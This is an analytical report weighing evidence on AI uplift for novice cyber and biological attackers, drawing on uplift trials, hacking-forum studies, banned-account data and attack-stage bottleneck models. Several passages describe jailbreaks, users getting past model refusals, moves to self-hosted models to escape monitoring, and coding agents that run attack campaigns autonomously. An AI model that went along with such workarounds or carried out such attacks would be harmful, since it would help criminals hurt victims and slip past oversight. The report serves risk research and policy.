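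Trial participants have permission for what they do, so they have no reason to fear arrest. Dupont and colleagues found forum members unsure whether using AI would expose them to the police, and an offender who avoids AI for that reason gets no help from it. Trials also differ in whether they leave the models' safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The RAND trial left safeguards on, and Aguirre and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the people who met refusals needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals might stop a casual offender, while a committed one might learn a jailbreak or switch to a model that refuses less.

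Most practice systems have no active defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the AI Security Institute moved beyond traditional capture-the-flag challenges because they are simpler than real networks and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. A beginner who runs every command an AI suggests may generate a lot of suspicious activity, which has no consequences on an unmonitored practice system but could end a real intrusion within minutes. Sperisen and colleagues add that defenders may also be gaining from AI, which a test of attackers alone does not measure.

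### Do trials understate or overstate uplift?

Righetti, of METR, says nobody yet knows whether biology trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps, but he considers underestimation an important possibility. A trial measures both what a model can do and how well participants can use it, and many participants may be slow learners. A trial conducted at a model's release will also miss whatever users learn later and any tools that people build over the following months to make the model more useful.

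Some attackers build software that lets an AI agent organise the stages of an attack. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk users did, and differed from them by using such software. They were probably not beginners, but some software of this kind is free.

The agent in RAND's later test was a different product from the chatbots in the trial, and it ran newer models. Its success shows that the trial was a poor guide to what attackers could do in the spring of 2026, but not that the trial understated the uplift from the chatbots of 2025.

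One reason trials may overstate uplift is that researchers do much of the work for participants. They choose a goal they know is achievable, explain it, and supply the equipment. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the work into tasks that participants never had to combine into one process. Hacking exercises are similarly designed so that the target can be breached.

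Much of this argument concerns how often people succeed rather than uplift. A free laboratory helps people with and without AI, so it could raise both success rates and leave the gap between them unchanged. The trial overstates uplift only if its artificial conditions favour the AI group. Leaving the control group without access to criminal suppliers favours the AI group. A practice system without defenders also does, if real defenders would catch AI users more often than people who understand their own commands.

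Trials therefore probably overstate AI's effect for some attacks and understate it for others. Where forums sell a cheap, working solution, a trial that compares AI with the open web will overstate how much AI matters to criminals. For an unusual target, or an attack that succeeds after hundreds of attempts, a short trial with one fixed target will more likely miss a real effect. Adding a second control group that is allowed to use pre-made tools would measure part of this error directly, but it would require more participants.

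### How large an effect a trial can detect

Even a perfectly realistic trial can miss a real effect if it is too small. Statistical power is the chance that a trial produces a significant result when AI has an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

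where p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the success rate with it, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level.

The RAND trial had about 78 people with AI and 78 without. If 20 per cent of the control group succeed and AI raises this to 40 per cent, the formula gives a required group size of 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 78 people. A trial of this size can therefore reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, but will often miss much smaller ones.

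Among novices, with perhaps 39 in each group, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 29 percentage points. Assuming a starting success rate of 5 per cent instead of 20 would lower it only to about 22 points.

RAND estimated an 18-point effect for novices on the easiest attack chain, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is still weak evidence that AI had an effect, because a gap of that size is between four and five times as likely if the true effect is 18 points as if it is zero. The lack of significance is not evidence that AI had no effect, since a comparison of 39 novices with 39 others would detect a true 18-point effect only about 43 per cent of the time. The evidence for an effect is weaker still if the comparison was picked as the most favourable of several.

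Results from small trials can also be too large. With 39 novices per group, a difference has to reach about 20 points to be significant. If the true effect is 18 points, every significant result will overstate it, and a reader who sees only those results will overestimate the effect.

The laboratory trial's plan was reasonable, but it overestimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would do so, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90 per cent power. Actual completion rates were around 6 per cent. With rates that low, even if AI had tripled a novice's odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, the trial would have had a 27 per cent chance of missing the effect.

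Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting the size of an effect and its margin of error instead of sorting results into significant and insignificant. They also set a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake when the decision is about dangerous abilities. Detecting a rise from 20 to 38 per cent would take about 160 novices per group under the stricter rule, compared with 96 under the usual one.

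### Remedies and what they cost

Some of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected require few resources. Researchers can have AI agents try the tasks before human participants do to find faulty ones, although agents may behave differently from people. After the trial, researchers can use the detailed logs that AI systems produce to adjust for dropouts or for control participants who used AI, but this cannot fix a badly designed trial.

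Better tasks take more work. Interviewees proposed shared libraries of standard tasks, which would spread that work across many trials and make results comparable. The organisations would have to agree on what to include, and developers might train models on any tasks that became public. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on a safe practice task predict the same people's results on a different but similar task. For example, they say the practice task could be required to explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That would be better than assuming the tasks are equivalent, but it would leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody could check the predictions against a real attack.

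For hacking trials, Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that this makes trials much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A trial with weak defenders could be as misleading as one with none.

Researchers can measure participants' experience with AI, give everyone the same training, or balance the groups by skill. Training removes one source of uncertainty but makes participants less like untrained offenders. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) notes that self-reported hacking skill can be unreliable, while rigorous tests take a lot of resources. Higher pay might imitate a criminal's financial motive, but research ethics forbid payments large enough to be coercive. A bonus for success also gives the control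 group a reason to cheat.

Researchers can reduce cheating by supplying locked-down laptops, separating the groups and monitoring the control group. Interviewees also suggested letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they had used AI, so that researchers could exclude their data. But tighter supervision makes the trial less like someone working alone at home.

A trial can keep the model fixed only if the developer guarantees access to one version throughout. By the time the results come out, attackers may have moved on to a better model. Another option is to compare customers who get a new product early with those who get it later, which also requires the company's cooperation.

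Companies often publish results without saying how long participants had or what they were asked to do, and this secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Paskov and colleagues describe giving full details only to approved readers, with advisory boards judging what is safe to release. This protects sensitive information, but nobody else can check the work.

The laboratory trial also occupied four people for more than a year, according to Righetti, who expects later trials to go faster. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for existing participants is straightforward. He also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models come out. This would keep the results current, but later recruits would probably have more experience with AI, so a rise in uplift could come from users' greater experience as well as better models.

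## Does quiet on the forums mean that little is happening?

Researchers who study forums do not need stand-ins for offenders, but they see only what offenders choose to write. Hughes and colleagues' case therefore rests largely on what forum members did not write. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. If AI gave many beginners new hacking abilities, some of them would boast about it, teach it or sell it.
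2. They would do so on forums that researchers can search, in words that a search would pick up.
3. Researchers searched and found almost nothing of the kind.
4. So AI has not given many beginners such abilities.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true, but the first two are only probable, so quiet forums make the conclusion more likely without proving it. How much more likely depends on how surprising the quiet would be if AI were helping. Suppose someone initially sees a 50 per cent chance that AI helps beginners a lot. If forums would stay quiet 90 per cent of the time when AI helps little and 30 per cent of the time when it helps a lot, quiet forums should lower that estimate to 25 per cent. If the second figure were 80 per cent instead of 30, the estimate should fall only to 47 per cent.

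### Would people who gained from AI talk about it?

Hughes and colleagues have good reasons to expect that forum members would talk about AI if it were helping them with attacks. AI is a popular subject on the forums, sellers could use it in their advertising, and anyone who could show beginners a repeatable method would gain status. Members did share methods that worked in other areas. One posted a guide to producing e-books with ChatGPT that included the prompts, and others openly sold fake nude images.

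Forum members talked less about automated article-writing as the method apparently began to work, but only after a period of frequent posts comparing notes. The 2025 posts show no such period for running cybercrime with agents, so it is unlikely that members had widely adopted the practice and then stopped mentioning it.

However, hackers have more to lose by talking. A guide to misusing a coding agent attracts competitors, as a guide to making e-books does, but it also shows the AI company what to block. In 2023, one forum member said that the few people who succeed with AI-generated influencers avoid attention, while some of the mediocre majority set themselves up as gurus. If the same is true of hacking, public posts come disproportionately from people who have had little success.

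A useful method may also fail to create a market on the forums because legitimate products already provide it. Some members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, and others usually told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. Hughes and colleagues say this is why no local market for such bots developed. The same could be true of other uses of agents, which makes the lack of a market weaker evidence that little is happening. Members did trade heavily in access to the mainstream models. Sophos also found sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but such a sale does not show what the buyer wants the model for.

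Someone with a capable assistant may not need a forum. Forum members complained of falling traffic and an ageing user base, but the decline began long before ChatGPT. Beginners were still posting in 2026, often to complain that AI tools had given them nothing useful. Beginners whose tools worked had less reason to ask for help, so complaints would be common on the forums even if many others were succeeding.

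People can also sell something they made with AI without saying so. Anthropic (2025) described a seller in the UK who had advertised ransomware on Dread and two other forums since at least January 2025. Prices ran from $400 for the ransomware to $1,200 for a tool that disguised programs from antivirus software. Anthropic judged from the seller's use of Claude that they could not write the encryption or fix faults without it. The adverts carried ordinary labels such as "[SELL]", and Anthropic does not say whether they mentioned AI. The seller had a reason to leave it out, since experienced members mocked AI-written malware. If the adverts didn't mention AI, a keyword search would probably miss them, and a researcher who found them would take the product for ordinary malware. Anthropic names no victims, so the case shows that a beginner made and marketed a product, but not how much harm it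 did.

By the spring of 2026, Sophos found self-described experienced users teaching others by sharing prompt templates and ways to write malicious scripts with AI. Hughes and colleagues had seen little prompt sharing in the 2025 posts, apart from jailbreaks. The change supports their view that useful methods eventually produce tutorials, but it also suggests that the quiet in 2025 was partly a delay.

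### Would they talk in public?

The forums in the Cambridge archive are open to anyone, and much of the business that starts on such forums continues in private. *Under the Underground* (Overdorf, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) studied leaked databases from three forums, including members' private messages. Among pairs of members where one had privately messaged the other, at most 3 per cent were also connected in public by one commenting on the other's post. The overlap was greater by a looser measure. On one of the forums, Carders, roughly half of the people who messaged each other had at some point commented in the same thread.

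Private messages tended to arrive in a burst within a few hours of a public post, so public posts probably prompted many of the private conversations. Earlier research had found that members used public posts mainly for advertising, and that private messages were a better sign of actual deals. It is therefore safer to infer a lack of trade from missing adverts than a lack of use from missing discussion.

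Overdorf and colleagues also trained a program to predict which public posts would lead to private messages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on the forum it was trained on, and 0.60 on a different forum. So public posts are a weak guide to private activity, and what researchers learn on one forum may not apply to another.

Some unskilled people who gain from AI have no reason to visit a forum. Anthropic also described North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies. North Korea used to train such workers for years, but these appeared unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude, and one asked how to use Outlook. This is employment fraud, not hacking, and Anthropic inferred the workers' skills from their questions. Even so, they seem to have gained a great deal from AI,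 and the government they worked for had no need to advertise on a forum.

Posts also come disproportionately from a small group of members. In the nine Dread communities that Sundriyal and colleagues studied, 8.8 per cent of accounts wrote 48.4 per cent of the posts and comments. The typical account outside that group wrote two posts or comments and was active for less than a day. A beginner who learned something useful and left would hardly show up in such data.

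Few mentions of AI are better evidence of low use in some communities than in others. The money-laundering community mentioned AI only five times, though its members talked a lot in general, with a median of four comments per post, the highest for any stage of fraud. If they had mentioned AI as often as the hacking community did, there would have been about 117 mentions. People who openly discuss laundering have no obvious reason to hide their use of a chatbot, so the low count probably reflects low use. The count of three in the community about getting past banks' defences is weaker evidence, because posts there drew fewer replies and often worked like listings, with any later dealings presumably happening elsewhere.

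Forum posts can also become a worse measure of AI use as that use spreads. In the communities trading stolen card data, where AI was still unusual, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, twice as many as other posts. In the hacking community, they drew no more comments than other posts, which Sundriyal and colleagues take as a sign that AI had become routine. People seldom mention routine tools, so counts of AI terms may level off while use continues to grow.

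### Would the search find it?

Hughes and colleagues excluded threads that began before November 2022, so their sample misses any older threads in which members were still posting about AI years later. They assumed that forum rules would lead members to start new threads for new subjects.

Their topic model failed to classify 43.7 per cent of threads on the AI boards they used to check it. If it missed the same share of AI threads elsewhere, a peak of 100 threads a month would be about 178. That is still less than 7 per cent of the roughly 2,600 threads a month in the sample, so AI would not be a dominant subject. But the model could identify a topic only from at least ten similar threads, so it was most likely to miss new subjects, such as agents in 2025.

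The language model used to find threads about AI coding labelled 97.3 per cent of the sample "other". The researchers do not report how many of these 95,292 threads were relevant. The model's instructions asked about "vibe coding" and "vibe hacking", so it may have missed people who described the same thing in other words. About 80 per cent of the threads it did select were relevant, but its detailed labels were nearly always wrong. The researchers noticed this only after the model had spent four days labelling the full sample. Their earlier test on 100 threads did not expose the fault because fewer than five received the labels for changed working habits or overcome obstacles.

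The 300 threads drawn at random are a limited check on this. Even if none of them contained an account of a beginner succeeding, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or nearly 1,000 threads in the full sample. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions, which makes so high a number implausible, but the study gives no count from that reading. This is good evidence that such accounts were uncommon on these forums, but weaker evidence about whether there were a few dozen.

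The update to July 2026 depends more on the language model, which selected 95 per cent of the threads that the researchers read (548 of 575), compared with 81 per cent of the threads coded by hand in the main study. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection is misleading when taken alone. Their finding that only skilled people benefited in 2026 is therefore less secure than their findings for 2025.

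### Forum posts and banned accounts in the same months

The main forum sample and Guru and colleagues' sample of banned accounts overlap in time by about nine months, from March to December 2025. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion on the forums of using agents to run cybercrime, yet 80 per cent of the 832 banned accounts had misused the coding agent Claude Code.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies counted different things. Hughes and colleagues looked for agents that ran the practical side of cybercrime, while most of the banned users had AI develop malware. Using Claude Code to write a program is what forum members called vibe coding, and the forum study found growing discussion of AI coding assistants.

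Anthropic's selection of accounts probably raised the percentage. If agent users were four times as likely as other users to leave enough detail for analysis, a true share of 50 per cent would appear as 80 per cent. For a true share of 5 per cent to appear as 80, they would have to be 76 times as likely, which is hard to believe. Selection affects only the percentage, not the count of 666 accounts that misused an agent.

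That number is also small enough to go unnoticed on the forums. If a tenth of these users each started one thread about it on a forum in the archive, that would add 67 threads to a sample of 97,895. A random draw of 300 threads would have about an 80 per cent chance of including none of them. Many of the users may never have visited these forums. The espionage group that Anthropic caught using Claude Code in 2025 would have had little reason to post on them.

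Dates could explain part of the gap, because Guru and colleagues do not say how many of the agent users were active after the forum sample ended. A delay in forum talk explains less of it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, AI directly carried out or orchestrated the work in most of the operations that Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026. By then forum members were discussing agents, but mainly for dull administrative jobs. If forum talk were only delayed, it should have begun to resemble what Anthropic was seeing, although Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report.

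Even if these explanations are right, criminals were using agents in 2025, and forum posts were not a reliable sign of it. Hundreds of people misused one company's agent and left hardly a trace on the forums. The narrower claim that ordinary forum members had not widely adopted agents to run their operations still holds. Neither source shows whether beginners gained, because Guru and colleagues do not say how many of the Claude Code users had little skill.

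### Unrecorded crime

Criminologists call crime that never reaches official records the "dark figure". They estimate it mainly with surveys that ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, reported or not. These surveys find far more crime than the police record, and the gap varies by offence. Victims usually report a stolen car, for example, because insurers require it, but they report fraud much less often.

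Forum posts probably have a similar problem. Hughes and colleagues infer that AI has helped spammers more than hackers because forums discuss AI spam often and AI hacking hardly at all. That inference is sound only if hackers are about as willing as spammers to describe what they do. If spammers are ten times as willing, equal use of AI would produce ten times as many posts about AI spam as about AI hacking.

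Victim surveys would not help much, because victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. Criminologists also ask people about their own offending, and Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing forum members. Interviews could reveal uses of AI that members do not post about, though they would miss anyone who avoids forums.

Another method estimates the size of a hidden group from the overlap between two incomplete lists:

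total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

If a company had banned 800 people for using AI to hack, researchers had found 2,000 forum members who did the same, and 16 people were on both lists, the estimated total number of people using AI to hack would be 100,000. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Someone who boasts on a forum is probably easier for a company to catch, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

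Nobody can do this calculation with the published data, because Anthropic anonymised the accounts and Hughes and colleagues did not try to identify forum members. An AI company's investigators could match its accounts to forum members. Anthropic's did so at least once, when they connected the ransomware seller's use of Claude to adverts on three forums.

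## What holds unskilled attackers back

AI assistance that improves results in a trial will change crime only if it removes something that was stopping attackers. If unskilled attackers mainly lack technical skill, a model that supplies it should lead to more successful attacks. If their main problem is turning stolen data into spendable money, better hacking will help them much less. Safeguards on AI models may also be holding attackers back, and that obstacle could disappear once attackers have a capable model without safeguards.

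### Do beginners still need skill?

Hughes and colleagues think pre-made tools had removed most of the skill barrier long before ChatGPT. They found that AI coding tools gave low-skilled forum members little beyond what they already got from ready-made scripts. The RAND trial seems to point the other way, because AI appeared to help novices, most of all on the first questions of each attack chain.

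Both findings can be right, because some pre-made tools take much more skill to use than others. A booter's customer only has to pay and name a website. Someone who downloads a free script has to install it, aim it at a suitable target and work out why it failed. Sellers used to charge confused customers for help with this, which shows that the tools took some skill. A chatbot can now give some of that help. AI therefore probably adds almost nothing where criminals sell a finished result, and rather more where they sell or give away a tool that the user has to operate.

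AI can help beginners start a task without helping them finish it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people with AI made their first requests for laboratory materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the right ones. They were also more likely to begin each task, but no more likely to complete the core sequence. A beginner who starts sooner and then gets stuck does little damage. However, criminals can use a chatbot to get started and then pay someone to do the parts they can't. No participant in either trial could pay for that kind of help.

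Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI may affect cybercrime most by putting legitimate programmers out of work and pushing some of them into crime. This fits poorly with their claim that technical skill matters only marginally. If that claim is right, an influx of skilled programmers should not change much, unless they bring other abilities, such as project management.

### Money, infrastructure and trust

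Hughes and colleagues use a model of criminal innovation that distinguishes barriers to entry, which stop people from starting, from bottlenecks, which stop a scheme from growing. Skill is a barrier to entry, while administration, customer management and money laundering are bottlenecks. Hacking trials end when the attack works, so they test whether people can get past the skill barrier but not whether they can overcome the bottlenecks.

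How much a gain in hacking would then matter depends on how the bottleneck works. Suppose a thief breaks into ten companies a month but has a money launderer who can handle only four payments. If AI doubles the break-ins to twenty, the thief still collects four payments, though perhaps from richer victims. Now suppose there is no such limit, but each break-in has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a payment. Doubling the break-ins then raises the average number of payments from four a month to eight. In both cases, twice as many companies suffer a break-in. A hacking trial would give the same result for both thieves, and neither the trials nor the forum studies show which one is more typical.

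Beginners also have trouble knowing whom to trust. Lin and colleagues paid for three malicious AI services in 2023 and received nothing. A more recent example is ARTEX, a program in which AI agents carry out attacks with little human help. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but modified copies and a paid edition remained in use. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in. A skilled user might find it by reading the code, but a beginner probably would not.

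Criminals now trade and steal access to AI models. Forum members resell chatbot accounts, ask for help after bans and complain that they quickly reach their usage limits. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an agent to take over AI models that their owners had left exposed. The agent used the models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Building such an agent takes more skill than a beginner has.

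The argument about money applies best to crime for profit. A hacktivist who wants to publish stolen records does not need a money launderer, nor does someone who wants to destroy data or spread a disease. Someone planning a biological attack would instead lack materials and a working laboratory, which Hong and colleagues supplied to their participants.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

In March 2025, Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues), which sets out a method for finding the obstacles that AI is most likely to remove. The paper uses a standard division of an attack into seven stages and lists ways attackers had tried to use AI at each stage, grouping delivery and exploitation together.

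| Stage | What the attacker does | Example of attempted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Researching an organisation's staff |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | Adding encryption to malware |
| Delivery and exploitation | Reaches the target and uses a weakness | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive |
| Installation | Gains a lasting foothold | Installing an email add-in silently |
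| Command and control | Directs the hijacked machines | Looking up network administration commands |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | Finding sensitive documents in a large collection |

They define a bottleneck as a stage where attackers face serious difficulty and defenders have a better chance of stopping them. For each stage, they propose asking how much time, effort and specialised knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They then ask how far AI could reduce those demands. If an attack takes 100 hours, including two spent writing emails and 60 searching for a vulnerability, an AI that writes the emails instantly saves only 2 per cent of the work, while one that halves the search saves 30 per cent.

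The researchers chose which attacks to study using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident databases and expert advice. Their collection includes phishing, malware, attacks that knock websites offline, and attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. They compare it to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, because it lets them check how much cheaper the same attacks become as AI improves.

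They then built 50 hacking challenges around the bottlenecks and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early Google model, which solved 12. It solved 40 per cent of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30 per cent of those about developing malware, 11 per cent of those about gathering information and 6 per cent of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Each figure is based on only a few challenges. The researchers also think the model did better at avoiding detection partly because those tasks seldom required a long series of exact commands, which it often got wrong. The scores are now out of date, and Sperisen and colleagues concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking ability much more widely available.

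The method has held up better than the scores, but it fits unskilled attackers imperfectly. Google's records of AI misuse came from known advanced persistent threats, and such groups can usually find or train experts. AI may help them mainly by saving labour, while a beginner is more likely to lack knowledge. The stages also end once the attacker has stolen or damaged the data, so an analysis built on them cannot identify money laundering as the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues propose comparing how long tasks take with and without AI, but their test scores are for a model working alone.

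*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), published a month later, also examined what AI adds at each of seven steps, and did the same for defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapted DeepMind's diagram of attack stages and concluded that AI could now support attackers at several of them. After the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommended focusing on measuring bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

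*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives each stage a probability and multiplies them:

chance of completing the attack = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here each p is the chance of getting through a stage after getting through all the earlier ones. Suppose a beginner's chances at four stages are 90, 80, 50 and 5 per cent. The chance of completing the attack is then 1.8 per cent. An AI that made the first three stages certain would raise this only to 5 per cent, but one that raised the chance at the last stage to 50 per cent would raise it to 18 per cent. A trial that tested only the easier stages could therefore show large gains while an attacker's overall chances stayed low.

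The paper identifies lateral movement and data theft as bottlenecks. Far more of the accounts Anthropic banned had used AI for malware development than for lateral movement, so most of the misuse Anthropic caught was at a stage where, by the paper's analysis, AI help matters less.

The figures are still very uncertain. For an attack that takes over an organisation's network, multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage gives an overall success rate of 8.4 per cent. A second estimate, based on test results for AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is 60 per cent. The paper calls this sevenfold gap an open question. Multiplying probabilities compounds their errors, so in a seven-stage attack, estimates that were each about a quarter too low would make the final figure seven times too low. The test result could also be too high if the practice network had no active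 defenders.

### What safeguards have done

About one in five AI users in the RAND trial, or roughly 16 people, met a refusal and needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient. But nobody in the trial used the same models without safeguards, so the trial cannot show how much larger the uplift would have been without them. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would not show this either, because participants who got further may have met more refusals by asking for more sensitive help.

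Forum members had complained that jailbreaks soon stopped working, and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) likewise found that simple, copied jailbreaks were increasingly ineffective. But one forum user in the security firm's next digest, *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), considered the restrictions on commercial models easy to remove.

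Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to limit large-scale misuse, even when individuals can get past them. Someone who wants one script needs a workaround only once, but someone running a business has to find a new one each time the AI company blocks the last.

The trade in fake nude images provides some of the best evidence that safeguards matter. In 2023, a forum seller could charge for such images, presumably because customers could not easily make their own. In early 2026, users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, could produce sexualised images of real people without special skill. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking sellers' prices to measure how well safeguards work. A fall in price could mean that safeguards had weakened, although cheaper computing or more competition would also lower prices.

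Safeguards probably don't explain all of the low uptake for hacking. If AI had little to offer beginners, as Hughes and colleagues also argue, there was little for safeguards to prevent. Some beginners tried Dark AI products that would discuss crime freely and still got nothing useful. But one of these products ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model from 2021, according to people who said they had developed it. Beginners on the forums in those years mostly had to choose between capable models with safeguards and weak models without them. Their failures therefore don't show what they could have done with a capable model that had no safeguards.

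The biology trial comes closer to testing this because its models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain why so few people with AI completed the core tasks. But 2026 models give better advice on several of these tasks, so safeguards may now have more to prevent.

### Models that anyone can download

If safeguards explain much of the calm on the forums, that calm shows that the safeguards work but is weak evidence of how dangerous the models would be without them. The calm may then not extend to open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical weights that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor it, ban its user or update it.

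In 2025, forum members who had tired of failing workarounds turned to self-hosted models. A workaround that succeeds on a downloaded copy keeps working because the developer cannot change that copy. But members found that these models were slower and much less capable than commercial ones and needed expensive hardware. In early 2026, Check Point Research still considered commercial models the productive choice, even for people with openly malicious aims. By spring, it had found a forum user recommending self-hosted models to avoid monitoring.

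Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which had caused alarm when Anthropic announced it in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He took this as a sign that people had exaggerated the danger.

By 30 October Lambert was less confident. Researchers had disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that month that some people called it "Black October". He says he is not a cybersecurity expert, but he still stood by most of his argument. He pointed out that finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit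 the page.

The early calm and the later disclosures provide little evidence about beginners. A month or two is a short time for criminals to adopt a new model, and forum members had been slow to take up agents. The disclosures show that people were finding more flaws, often in order to fix them, but not who was exploiting those flaws.

ARTEX provides more direct evidence of what attackers used. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public internet. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that criminals often chose Chinese models because they were cheaper to run. In one campaign, the agents produced more than 400,000 messages while working on 292 targets, with no instructions from the attacker after setup. These figures measure activity, and the number of successful break-ins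 could be much smaller. The agents still made mistakes, and experts thought ordinary security precautions were enough to protect companies.

Some ARTEX users were skilled. The program is built for penetration testing, so some of the systems probably belonged to legitimate testers. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account of research by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a Chinese espionage group that ran the program with a DeepSeek model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in eleven days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. Such a group could have broken in without AI, and CrowdStrike thinks it probably used ARTEX to get into more organisations in less time.

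Attackers who used a DeepSeek model may not have run their own copy, because DeepSeek sells online access as well as publishing its models' weights. DeepSeek can still see the attackers who buy access, but Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see either group. A fall in the number of accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI ban for hacking could therefore mean that fewer people are misusing AI, or that more of them have switched to other models.

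## Have agents overtaken the findings of 2025?

RAND's trial of chatbots ended in January 2026, and its results came out on 28 May. Four weeks later, RAND published a second study, in which a coding agent solved the challenges that nearly everyone in the trial had failed. By the end of the year, agents were passing much harder tests, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some findings that seem to contradict each other come from different stages of this change.

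| Study | Period of the data | AI in use | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, forum conversations | January–July 2025 | Whatever members discussed | 2026 |
| Hong and colleagues, biology laboratory trial | Mid-2025 | Chatbots, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 |
| Hughes and colleagues, main forum sample | November 2022–December 2025 | Whatever members discussed, mainly chatbots and coding assistants | March 2026 |
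| Aguirre and colleagues, RAND trial | September 2025–January 2026 | Chatbots: o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2026 |
| AWS, firewall campaign | January–February 2026 | At least two commercial AI services | 2026 |
| Guru and colleagues, banned accounts | March 2025–March 2026 | Claude models, mostly through the agent Claude Code | 2026 |
| Sperisen and colleagues, RAND follow-up | Around April 2026 | Agent: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | June 2026 |
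| Hughes and colleagues, update | Up to July 2026 | Whatever members discussed, including agents | 2026 |
| Anthropic, selected cases | December 2025–August 2026 | Claude models, mostly as agents | September 2026 |
| AISI, Zero Energy | November 2026 for the newest model | Agents: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 |

Hughes and colleagues found almost no talk of agents running criminal operations, while AI directed or carried out most of the operations that Anthropic described. But the main forum sample ends on 10 December 2025, the month Anthropic's cases begin, so the two barely overlap in time. The biology trial also used models from mid-2025, and its result doesn't rule out that newer models give novices better advice.

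Dates do not explain every difference. The RAND trial overlapped in time with Anthropic's study of banned accounts, but the trial's participants had chatbots, while most of the banned users had misused an agent. The trial therefore tested less advanced tools than some criminals were using at the time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* suggests how quickly such results go out of date. AISI rates hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the longest task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have roughly quadrupled between the August 2025 models in the RAND trial and the publication of the trial's results. The estimate is rough because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but the next two leading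 models exceeded the trend.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour from prompts that required no knowledge of hacking, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers intervened only when a process hung.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve such challenges. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already, because an agent can write and run the attack code that script kiddies used to get from others.

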